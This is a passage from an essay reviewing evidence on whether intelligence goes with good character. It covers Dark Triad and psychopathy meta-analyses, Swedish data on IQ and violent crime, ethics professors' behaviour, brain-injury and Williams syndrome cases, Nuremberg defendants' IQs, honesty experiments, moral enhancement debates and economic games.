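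That last step depends on the moral realism he admits to, and someone would still have to make sure the agent's goals included the pursuit of wisdom. But his description of changeable goals seriously challenges the argument that intelligent agents will protect whatever goals they have. An agent without settled goals has nothing definite to protect, and further learning could make it kinder or less kind.

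## Correlations between intelligence and antisocial traits in people

Psychologists have measured something close to Aaronson's angle between intelligence and good character in people. For decades they have given the same people intelligence tests and tests of antisocial personality, and criminologists have compared intelligence scores with criminal records. In this section, intelligence means a score on a test of cognitive ability. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

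### Measuring the Dark Triad

Much of the research concerns the Dark Triad, which consists of psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive, antisocial behaviour), Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and narcissism (a grandiose sense of one's own importance). Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires, and *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) describes the most common ones. The Short Dark Triad covers all three traits in 27 statements, and the Dirty Dozen does so in 12. Mach-IV measures only Machiavellianism, using 20 statements about manipulative tactics, human nature and morality. For example, people score higher if they agree that you should give others your real reasons only when it is useful.

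Psychopathy can also be measured without relying on people's own word. For the Psychopathy Checklist, a trained assessor typically interviews a person, often a prisoner or a patient, reads the official records and gives a score from 0 to 40. Part of the score reflects charm, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Another part, which researchers call Factor 2, reflects impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and a history of crime. Because the total mixes motive with behaviour, a cold, controlled prisoner can get the same score as a hot-headed one with a long record.

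None of these tests measures how well a person manipulates others, and someone who believes in using flattery may be bad at it. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, notes that there is no convincing evidence that people who score high on Machiavellianism plan their behaviour carefully.

Researchers report their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The table shows what four negative correlations would mean if intelligence and an antisocial trait both followed a bell curve.

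| Correlation | Variation in the trait that intelligence accounts for | Random pairs in which the more intelligent person has less of the trait | People with an IQ of 130 who have more of the trait than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 | 0.5% | 52% | 44% |
| −0.20 | 4% | 56% | 34% |
| −0.30 | 9% | 60% | 26% |
| −0.50 | 25% | 67% | 12% |

With no correlation, the last two columns would both show 50%. The largest reviews find a correlation of about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which is therefore almost useless for judging an individual. If a lack of psychopathy counted as good character, Aaronson's angle would be about 86 degrees.

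### Evil geniuses and compensators

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested two rival predictions in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. The "evil genius" hypothesis holds that intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative traits, perhaps because they can more easily escape the consequences of treating people badly. A swindler who can talk his way out of trouble, for example, has less reason to stop. The "compensatory" hypothesis holds that people manipulate others when they lack the ability to succeed in more respectable ways, like a student who cheats because he can't pass otherwise.

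The evil genius hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between intelligence and the Dark Triad, and the compensatory hypothesis predicts a negative one. But a negative correlation would not show that people were compensating, since it would also appear if greater understanding made people kinder.

O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 independent samples totaling 10,313 people, excluding prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits lay between −0.05 and 0.03, and none differed significantly from zero. But results varied across samples by more than chance would explain. The correlation between Machiavellianism and intelligence was 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other adults. Such comparisons rest on only a few studies, so they can suggest further research but are not reliable findings.

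Michels gathered 143 studies, most of them on psychopathy, with offenders among the participants. The average correlation with intelligence was −0.08 for psychopathy (34,253 people). It was 0.02 for both Machiavellianism (1,901 people) and narcissism (2,634 people), and neither of these two results differed significantly from zero.

*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy. The correlation was −0.13 for both antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, a pattern of aggression and rule-breaking in young people. It was slightly positive, at 0.06, for oppositional defiant disorder, in which a child is persistently angry and defiant.

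Intelligence correlates differently with different parts of psychopathy, which the figures for total psychopathy don't show. Michels found that more intelligent people scored lower on Factor 2, the impulsive and criminal part, but found no link between intelligence and charm or manipulation. The 2019 review, however, found a positive link with this interpersonal part and a negative one with the affective part, which covers callousness and lack of remorse. The affective part comes closest to a lack of moral motivation, so this is some evidence that more intelligent people care slightly more about others. The positive link may reflect how assessors judge glibness rather than greater manipulativeness, since a prisoner who struggles to find words will not seem glib.

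In both reviews the results for psychopathy varied considerably between studies, and differences in age, sex, country and type of test did not consistently explain why. Michels also obtained the original scores of 966 people from seven studies. Within most of these studies the correlation was about −0.1, but in the pooled scores it was −0.32. Michels suggests that the separate studies may have understated the link because each covered a narrow range of people. If everyone in a prison has a fairly high psychopathy score, for example, the scores vary too little to show much of a link with intelligence. But pooling can also exaggerate a link if some studies recruited people who were both less intelligent and more psychopathic than those in other studies.

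Michels used the same scores to look for a curve, which would appear if psychopathy became more common again among the most intelligent, and found no meaningful sign of one. But the average IQ was only 93, so if the scores were normally distributed, only about three of the 966 people had an IQ above 130. With so few, the sample could not show much about psychopathy among highly intelligent people, even if it were fairly common among them.

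### Results that disagree

*Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports larger correlations among 701 people. IQ correlated at −0.20 with narcissism and −0.24 with sadism, but −0.02 with Machiavellianism. Sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain or humiliation, is closer to hostility than any Dark Triad trait, and the reviews did not cover it. Erceg and colleagues say they are unsure why their results differ from the meta-analyses. One sample is not enough to overturn the meta-analyses, but the result for sadism deserves a larger study.

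The best evidence for the evil genius hypothesis concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Christopher Kowalski and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking it to Machiavellianism, as reported by Dolan (2018). According to *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (Stefanova, Scheepers and colleagues, 2024), Kowalski's team attributed the link to the tactical and analytical skills that go with Machiavellianism, and found no such link for psychopathy or narcissism.

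Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, also found a positive correlation of 0.15 between Machiavellianism and fluid ability, but it came from only three samples with 1,070 people. The correlation with general ability was 0.01 across 17 samples. The correlations they compiled, held in the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, come from research up to 2013, so Kowalski's later study is separate evidence for the link.

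Other results in the same tables are hard to reconcile with the idea that manipulative people are cleverer. People with higher fluid ability were slightly less manipulative and slightly more trusting, although many people expect cynics to be clever. Fluid ability had a correlation of 0.07 with being non-manipulative, across 53 samples and 71,738 people, and 0.09 with trust. If Machiavellians are better at unfamiliar problems, manipulativeness and distrust are probably not the reason.

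In the same tables, compassion had a correlation of 0.21 with general ability, across 357,568 people, and −0.05 with fluid ability. The first figure seems to favour the view that intelligence makes people kinder, but it comes from only 17 samples, so one very large survey probably dominates the average. The largest survey in the database was Project Talent, which tested American high school students in 1960. Stanek and Ones (2023) report in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* that some of their results were weaker without it.

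The results are clearer for emotional intelligence, which is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions and differs from what IQ tests measure. People with more of it tend to score lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, although some researchers have worried that it helps people manipulate others. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) combined 38 studies and found a correlation of −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.17 with psychopathy, after correcting for measurement error. The correlation with narcissism was 0.02.

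Emotional intelligence correlated negatively with Machiavellianism both when researchers measured it with tests that had right and wrong answers (−0.31) and when they asked people to rate themselves (−0.27), so flattering self-ratings do not seem to explain the link. But many researchers treat empathy as a core part of emotional intelligence, so a negative link with callousness is partly built into the definition. The correlation between emotional intelligence and psychopathy also depends heavily on the psychopathy test used. It was −0.43 with the Dirty Dozen and −0.03 with the Psychopathy Checklist.

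Shukla and Upadhyay separated feeling what others feel from understanding it, which is close to the distinction between moral motivation and moral competence. Across 14 studies with 5,328 people, sharing others' feelings correlated at −0.35 with psychopathy, −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.13 with narcissism. Understanding others' feelings correlated at only −0.09 with Machiavellianism and had no significant link with narcissism. So people with these two traits seem to lack feeling for others more than understanding of them. However, most of the studies asked people to rate their own understanding, and Shukla and Upadhyay cite an earlier finding that such ratings reflect motivation to empathise rather than skill.

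### Intelligence and violent crime

Intelligence correlates much more clearly with crime than with personality test results. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Nearly all Swedish men had to take an intelligence test for military service at about age 18, and a national register records every conviction. Men with at least one violent conviction by 2009 averaged 3.8 on the test's nine-point scale, compared with 5.2 for men with none, a gap of about 0.7 of a standard deviation, or roughly 10 IQ points.

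Poverty might explain this, if it both lowers test scores and leads to crime. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for the family's income, whether the boy lived with a single mother and how urban the area was, the coefficient for intelligence in their statistical model hardly changed, from −0.19 to −0.18.

The researchers then compared brothers, who share much more of their upbringing than three census questions can measure. The coefficient was −0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 between half-brothers who grew up together and −0.10 between full brothers. By a rough calculation, a man of average intelligence had about a 6% chance of a violent conviction. An unrelated man one standard deviation below him had about an 11% chance, and a full brother one standard deviation below him had about an 8% chance.

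Test error accounts for some of this drop. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so chance errors make up a larger share of the difference between them than of the difference between strangers. Frisell and colleagues estimated that errors alone would reduce the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The coefficient fell further, so something brothers share must explain part of the link between intelligence and violence. After allowing for test error, roughly 60% to 70% of the link remains.

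Something other than intelligence may explain this remainder. Genes may contribute, since full brothers differ in about half of the genes that vary between people. A boy who is already in trouble at 15 may also miss school and do worse on the test three years later. Even so, comparing brothers provides far stronger evidence than a simple correlation, and the results make it unlikely that poverty or upbringing explains the whole link.

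If intelligence reduces violence, it may do so through impulse control. Michels notes that more intelligent people tend to be less impulsive and less aggressive, which fits the finding that Factor 2 is the part of psychopathy that correlates negatively with intelligence. A man who hits a stranger in a bar usually harms his own interests, so better planning would stop him even if he cared no more about the stranger. Frisell and colleagues did not measure impulse control, so they could not estimate how much of the link between intelligence and violence it explains.

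More intelligent men also tend to have better jobs, and so more to lose. A surgeon who wants to hit a rival risks his career if he does. The Swedish study adjusted for each man's family income in childhood but not for his later earnings. Higher earnings may be one way intelligence reduces violence, and this too would leave a man's motives unchanged.

*Crime and victimisation in people with intellectual disability* compared official records of people with an intellectual disability and people in the wider community. Fewer than 10% of each group had a record of offending, but violent offending was about six and a half times as common among people with a disability. The study suggests that they more often end up in dangerous and ambiguous situations, in which a person may become either the victim or the offender. A general willingness to break the law would not explain this pattern, because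 their overall rate of offending was no higher.

The remaining explanation is that intelligent offenders avoid conviction, but this is unlikely to account for the whole Swedish pattern. By the same rough calculation, men one standard deviation below average in intelligence were more than four times as likely to have a violent conviction as men one standard deviation above. If both groups were equally violent, the more intelligent men would have had to escape conviction far more often over two or three decades. That is hard to believe for assaults, where the victim can often name the attacker.

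Studies that ask people about their own crimes can include offences that the police and courts missed. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review that found the link between low intelligence and delinquency in self-reports as well as in official records. Differences in who escapes conviction therefore probably explain only a small part of the link with violence. They could matter much more for fraud, which may go unnoticed for years. Registers of violent crime also exclude fraud, even when the police detect it.

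### Whether abler people hide their traits

People who enjoy exploiting others may not admit it on a questionnaire, and the more intelligent among them may be better at working out which answers look bad. The near-zero correlations in the Dark Triad reviews could therefore hide a real link. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and hostility were 0.2. If each extra standard deviation of intelligence also led people to understate their hostility by 0.2 standard deviations, a questionnaire would show no correlation. If there were no true link, the same faking would produce a correlation of about −0.2, making it look as though intelligence made people kinder.

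There is evidence that more intelligent people are better at faking. Pauls and Crost reported in 2005 that cognitive ability predicted how successfully people faked personality tests when asked to do so. In 2009, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion studied a questionnaire about past experience that more than 17,000 real job applicants had filled in. To detect faking, some questions asked about experience with things that did not exist. Applicants with higher mental ability were less likely to claim such experience, but those who did fake gained more from it.

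This result may mean that more intelligent applicants were more honest, perhaps because they had less need to lie, or that they recognised the traps. Job applicants also have much more reason to fake than volunteers in an anonymous study, who can gain only a better opinion of themselves by appearing kind. The studies show that intelligence could distort answers to the questionnaires, but not that the distortion is large enough to hide a link of any particular size between intelligence and antisocial traits.

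The Psychopathy Checklist can partly test whether intelligent people hide psychopathic traits on questionnaires, because assessors use records as well as what people say about themselves. A clever prisoner might charm an assessor, but would find it harder to remove a conviction from his file. If intelligent people were hiding a strong tendency towards psychopathy, it should show up in their checklist scores. Most of the studies that Michels reviewed used the checklist, and the overall correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was slightly negative.

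Results from the checklist may also be skewed because so many of the people who take it are in prison. If low intelligence and psychopathy each make prison more likely, an intelligent prisoner is more likely than usual to be psychopathic, because low intelligence doesn't explain why he is there. This makes the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy more positive among prisoners than in the general population, so it cannot explain the slight negative correlation. But these samples leave out psychopaths who were intelligent enough to stay out of prison, and nobody knows how many there are.

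O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking other people to rate a person's character. This would help measure traits that friends and colleagues can see, but would help less with cruelty shown only to strangers. Economic games avoid relying on self-description by recording what people do with money, though players may still behave well because someone is watching.

### The conduct of ethics professors

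Intelligence tests measure moral understanding only indirectly. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust instead studied people who think about right and wrong for a living. In 2014 they published a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The survey covered topics such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat, phoning one's mother and answering students' emails. Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some answers by looking up voting records and sending emails that appeared to come from students.

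The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but they did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of them. For example, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a rate not clearly lower than in the other groups. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that contemporary ethics books of the kind borrowed mainly by professors and advanced students were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects.

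These results count against the view that moral competence reliably comes with moral motivation. Ethicists presumably know more than chemists about the arguments against eating meat, and they more often accept the conclusion. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as their peers rather than to be good. If so, someone who learns that a common practice is wrong may condemn it but keep doing it because everyone around him still does.

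But these professors chose their own subjects. Some people may take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and they might have behaved worse if they had studied chemistry. All the groups were also highly educated, so the comparison shows little about the effects of intelligence itself. Skill at making moral arguments may not be the kind of understanding that Aristotle or Railton had in mind, which involves noticing what matters in a situation and responding to it.

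Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of questions. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

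## Cases and interventions that change ability or character alone

Brain injuries, genetic conditions and experiments can affect intelligence or character alone, so they are better evidence about whether the two are separable than comparisons of professors or conscripts. In the clinical cases below, intelligence means an IQ score unless otherwise noted.

Suppose all the strong swimmers in one town are also strong runners. People might conclude that both sports depend on a single ability, fitness. Then one swimmer damages her knee and can no longer run, but swims as fast as before. Her case shows that running requires something swimming doesn't, which no correlation could have shown. It doesn't show how often people have one ability without the other, because most people's knees are fine. Running might also be more demanding, so that any injury would affect it first. A runner who hurts his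 shoulder and can still run but not swim would rule that out. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. For intelligence and character, the pair would be someone whose character got worse while his intelligence stayed intact, and someone with low intelligence and a warm character.

### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. He was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterwards he put his savings into a business that others had warned him against, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another, and two marriages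 ended in divorce. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests.

He also kept his moral competence, at least in conversation. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio asked him to suggest solutions to social problems, predict the consequences of actions and reason about moral dilemmas, and he did as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that after listing several sensible options, the patient said he still wouldn't know what to do.

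One reading is that EVR stopped caring about other people. Schneider and Koenigs note that researchers had coined "pseudopsychopathy" for patients with this kind of damage because their personality changes resembled psychopathy. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* counts EVR's case among several that link such damage to a lack of regard for others' feelings.

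But if EVR had merely become selfish, he should have looked after himself, and instead he ruined himself. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa had studied more than 25 patients injured as adults and reported that they did not generally steal or attack people. The harm they did was usually to themselves.

A card game the group devised shows the same pattern. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but cost $1,250 in penalties over every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but cost $250 in penalties over every ten, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the lower-paying decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. The patients themselves lose money by these choices, so they aren't acting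 selfishly.

The Iowa group concluded that feelings normally draw people's attention to the consequences of their options as they choose, and that these patients have lost that help. On this account, EVR may have wanted much the same things as before but failed to act on them. The account doesn't rule out a change of motive, because if his own future no longer moves him when he chooses, his wife's may not either. His conduct alone cannot show whether his motives changed, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead one to expect.

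EVR's case also separates intelligence from character less cleanly than it first appears. If intelligence is the ability to understand the world and reach one's goals, his declined badly, whatever his IQ. He could solve a psychologist's problems but could no longer run his own life. The case shows that test skill and moral knowledge can survive when conduct collapses, but it is not an example of a capable agent turning bad.

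### Frontal injury in infancy

In 1999 the Iowa group described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. By 14 she needed residential treatment, and she went on to steal, lie constantly and abuse people verbally and physically. Surgeons removed a tumour from the other patient when he was three months old. As an adult he ran up debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt. Both came from stable homes with college-educated parents and had well-adjusted siblings, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

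Both had normal scores on tests of general knowledge, memory, language and arithmetic. Unlike EVR, they did badly on moral reasoning. When asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to. They also thought of few ways to resolve a quarrel. The Iowa group suggested that the two had never learned the moral facts that people injured as adults still remember.

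The two cases bear on Railton's suggestion that responding to evidence and responding to moral considerations develop from a common root. The patients learned to read, spell and do sums normally but did not learn moral rules, which suggests that the two kinds of learning can develop separately. But they also failed a puzzle that requires planning, and they learned poorly from rewards and penalties in the card game. Railton could accept the explanation that they may have lacked a general ability to learn from bad outcomes, which learning morality depends on more than learning spelling does.

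Both moral competence and motivation were impaired in both patients, so neither is an example of the amoralist, who understands morality perfectly but does not care about it. Their aggression was impulsive and their attempts to cover up what they had done were childishly transparent, so they did not behave like calculating villains either.

Two cases are also weak evidence of what usually follows such an injury. Even if only half of infants with this damage developed severe antisocial behaviour, two patients picked at random would both have it a quarter of the time. And these patients were not picked at random, because people whose lives go well after an early injury have less reason to see a neurologist about their behaviour.

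Other cases have turned out differently. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an eight-year-old, GC, with damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes. GC had trouble with self-control and abstract thinking, but language, memory, and social and emotional functions were considerably preserved. GC may still develop behavior problems later, since the second Iowa patient was not especially disruptive in his early school years but became much worse after leaving school.

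*E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury much like that of Phineas Gage, the railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848. Despite the similar injury, E.L. showed none of the emotional and behavioural changes associated with Gage over eight years of testing. The injury damaged only one side of E.L.'s frontal lobes, which may have let the rest of his brain compensate.

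### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome comes close to the other half of the double dissociation, low intelligence with a warm character. People with this rare genetic condition are missing about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Their average IQ is between about 55 and 70, depending on the test, and they are unusually friendly. As children they readily approach strangers, and as adults they rate strangers in photographs as more approachable than other people do.

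The friendliness of people with Williams syndrome doesn't seem to come from an unusual grasp of other minds. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with the syndrome were no better than other children with intellectual disabilities at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Andreia Santos and colleagues reported in 2010 that children with the syndrome showed no sign of racial stereotypes, although they had the usual gender stereotypes. The researchers linked the absence of racial stereotypes to a lack of social fear. If they are right, some hostility to outsiders depends more on fear than on faulty reasoning.

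Friendliness doesn't necessarily reflect moral motivation, however. A child who runs up to a stranger may want company, or may fail to notice a threat, without caring especially about the stranger's welfare. Many people with Williams syndrome also find it hard to keep friends, and their trust makes them easy to exploit. Low intelligence doesn't explain their friendliness, since most conditions that lower intelligence don't make people so sociable. The syndrome shows that people can be warm towards others without a high IQ, but not how a high IQ would affect their warmth.

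### The Nuremberg defendants

The best-known examples of intelligent people who took part in atrocities come from the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46. Gustave Gilbert, the American prison psychologist, gave 21 of the leading Nazi defendants a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue intelligence test. Their scores ranged from 106 to 143 and averaged 128, which is higher than about 97% of people score.

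| Defendant | Position | IQ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | President of the central bank | 143 | Acquitted |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death sentence |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death sentence |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years in prison |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Head of the security police | 113 | Death sentence |
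| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 | Death sentence |

The individual scores are not precise. Gilbert gave Germans a test designed for Americans and compared them with American norms. The scoring also allows for age, so the oldest defendants needed fewer correct answers to reach a given IQ. And three of the worst offenders, Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels, had killed themselves before they could be tested. But even after correcting for all of this, a group with an average of 128 would hardly count as unintelligent.

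The scores show that intelligence at this level does not always prevent a person from helping to organise mass murder. Seyss-Inquart oversaw the deportation of more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands. The scores do not show that intelligence makes such conduct more likely. These men had risen to the top of a modern state, and Gilbert thought the results showed only that people who succeed in any field, including crime, tend to be more intelligent than average. A fair comparison would be with ministers, generals and bankers in other countries, who might well have scored about the same.

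The results would also be consistent with a fairly strong link between intelligence and good character. Even at a correlation of −0.5 with an antisocial trait, 12% of people with an IQ of 130 would have more of the trait than average. A country of 70 million has about 1.6 million people with an IQ above 130, so a murderous government could easily find enough highly intelligent people with above-average levels of the trait to fill its offices.

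The eleven men sentenced to death averaged about 126 and the other ten about 131. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. The court was also judging what the men had done, and their motives probably ranged from Streicher's open hatred to careerism.

### Teaching children to understand other minds

In an experiment, researchers can increase one ability and watch what people do with it. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues did this with three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. Most children under about four don't yet understand that someone else can believe something false.

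The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes a game in which each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while an experimenter had her eyes closed. The experimenter then asked where the sweet was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to. A child could win the sweet only by pointing to the empty cup, and needed to win ten sweets to keep a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

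They then randomly split the children into two groups, and each group had six training sessions, held every other day. One group learned about beliefs. For example, a child would open a pencil box, find something other than pencils, and discuss what a person who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The other group did exercises on physical concepts such as quantity. When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the others in fewer than two out of ten, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

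This is close to the test of exposure suggested in the worked example. The children had been dismayed to lose sweets while they were still telling the truth, so they presumably wanted to win all along. They had been honest at least partly because they didn't realize they could make someone else believe something false, and many of them did so once they saw how.

One reason for caution is that lying to win a hiding game is closer to bluffing at cards than to cheating a friend, and a three-year-old may not think it wrong. The training may also have suggested that tricking people was allowed, because adults showed children boxes with misleading contents. Finally, the researchers chose children who had never lied in the game, so the result is weak evidence about those who had already discovered deception.

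Better understanding of other people's minds can also make children more likely to tell polite lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing gift to see who would pretend to like it to spare the giver's feelings, then worked with 66 who had not. A group of 32 spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffing and jokes, while 34 read stories about physical events. Two weeks later the first group was more likely to tell the polite lie, but the difference was gone after six months. Each group had a single teacher throughout, so some of the effect may have come from the teacher.

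Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which empathy training did not lead children to tell kind lies more often. In these experiments, understanding other minds helped younger children to win sweets and older ones to be polite. How the children used the ability seems to have depended on what the situation gave them a reason to want.

### Stimulating the brain to increase honesty

*Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to change honesty directly. The researchers asked 145 people to roll a die and report the results, and paid more for some numbers than for others. Nobody checked the rolls, but researchers can estimate how much a group cheats by comparing its reports with the results expected by chance. For example, if half of all rolls should win, an honest person will report ten wins out of ten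 only about one time in a thousand.

Maréchal and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the side of the front of the brain, while people did a task in which they could cheat for money. The current, which makes brain cells there more likely to fire, reduced cheating by more than half. In a second experiment, with 156 people, it reduced cheating when the cheater kept the money but not when another person benefited.

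The current did not affect people's choices about financial risk or delayed rewards, according to the University of Zurich's *Brain stimulation influences honest behavior*. This makes it less likely that the current just made people more cautious or patient. It seems to have changed how they chose between honesty and money. Honesty may have come to matter more to them, or they may have become better at acting on the value they already placed on it. The experiment doesn't show which happened, but neither change would require people to become more intelligent.

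About 8% of the participants cheated at every opportunity, and the current did not reduce their number. The researchers inferred that the current helps only people who feel a conflict. That is plausible, but 8% of 145 is about 12 people, some of whom did not receive the current, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on them.

The main result also needs further experimental support. It fits a 2014 study by Lusha Zhu and colleagues, who found that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on either side were more willing to deceive others for their own gain. But *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes the few deception studies that applied direct current to the front of the brain as contradictory, with negligible effects. In *Does Gender Make a Difference in Deception?*, the type of stimulation affected overall honesty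 (*p* = 0.038), but the data did not establish that the effect was larger when honesty conflicted with profit, which Maréchal's explanation would predict.

### Whether to make people more intelligent

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that it could be dangerous to increase people's intelligence with drugs, implants or genetic changes before finding a way to improve their morals. Restating the argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they say it is easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most drivers, for example, could kill several people on any given day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Raising intelligence would speed up scientific progress, which puts more destructive weapons within reach of more people, and in a large enough population a few people will want to use them.

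The chance that someone will try to cause a global catastrophe depends partly on how many people have the means. Suppose each person with the means has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one will try is about 0.1%. If a million people do, it is about 63%. If greater intelligence also improved people's motives enough to halve each person's chance of trying, the risk with a million people would still be about 39%.

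Halving is a generous assumption, even given the link between intelligence and violence among the Swedish conscripts, because much of that violence was probably impulsive, while a catastrophe of this kind takes planning. But the example leaves out the defences that cleverer people could build, such as better vaccines. Persson and Savulescu say they have not tried to settle whether scientific progress is good or bad on balance.

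In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, the philosopher John Harris rejects the argument. He maintains that the only reliable ways to improve people's morals, now or in the foreseeable future, are long-established ones such as education, socialisation and parental supervision. He thinks better reasoning can defeat racism, for example, because racism rests partly on false beliefs. He points out that incompetent people with dangerous weapons are a threat too, and greater intelligence would presumably reduce that threat.

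Persson and Savulescu agree that learning the facts can reduce racism, but they doubt that it removes people's underlying hostility to outsiders, which they think can return when resources become scarce. Their main reply to Harris relies on his admission that people are very bad at doing what they know they should. If someone knows what is right and doesn't do it, teaching him more about it won't obviously help. This argument is compatible with moral internalism, because internalists also accept that people can be weak-willed.

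The reply is a good objection to the claim that better reasoning is enough, but a weaker one to the claim that reasoning helps, since people often give in to temptation through poor planning. A man who knows that he becomes violent when drunk can arrange not to drink, and a more intelligent man may see sooner that he needs to. But such planning helps only someone who wants to behave better, and Persson and Savulescu worry most about people who don't.

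*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether one could improve intelligence and morals separately, arguing that cognitive flourishing requires certain moral goods. A good scientist, for instance, has to treat her critics' objections fairly. This may be true of an admirable intellectual life, but someone can be good enough at chemistry to make a poison without having these moral goods.

Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement, because finding a safe way to improve people's motives is a hard scientific problem. Persson and Savulescu already favour pursuing both together, but they admit that biological methods of moral enhancement are a long way off. Such methods would probably have to do more than the current used in the Zurich experiment, which made ordinary people cheat less but had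 no detectable effect on those who cheated whenever they could.

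## Economic games on intelligence, deliberation and selfishness

Economists study selfishness by paying people to play simple games in which they can gain at someone else's expense. The players know every option and payoff from the start, so nobody behaves differently because they found an option that others missed. Games therefore come closer than questionnaires or crime records to the test suggested in the worked example, which varies ability and holds the options fixed. Experimenters can also change how much people think before choosing. In this section, intelligence means a score on a reasoning test, and deliberation means thinking a choice over, which people of any intelligence can do.

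### The games and their payoffs

In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. A purely selfish player keeps all of it. The recipient can't retaliate, so fear can't explain a gift, but a wish to look generous to the experimenter might.

In a public goods game, several players each decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. Nava, Margoni and colleagues (2023), in *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, put players in groups of three, gave each player four lottery tickets, doubled each group's contributions and split the result equally. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with eight tickets. But a player gets back only two thirds of a ticket for each one he contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If the other two contribute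 everything, he ends up with 9⅓ tickets and they have 5⅓ each.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs below, in points, come from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019.

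| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 each | 12 for you, 50 for him |
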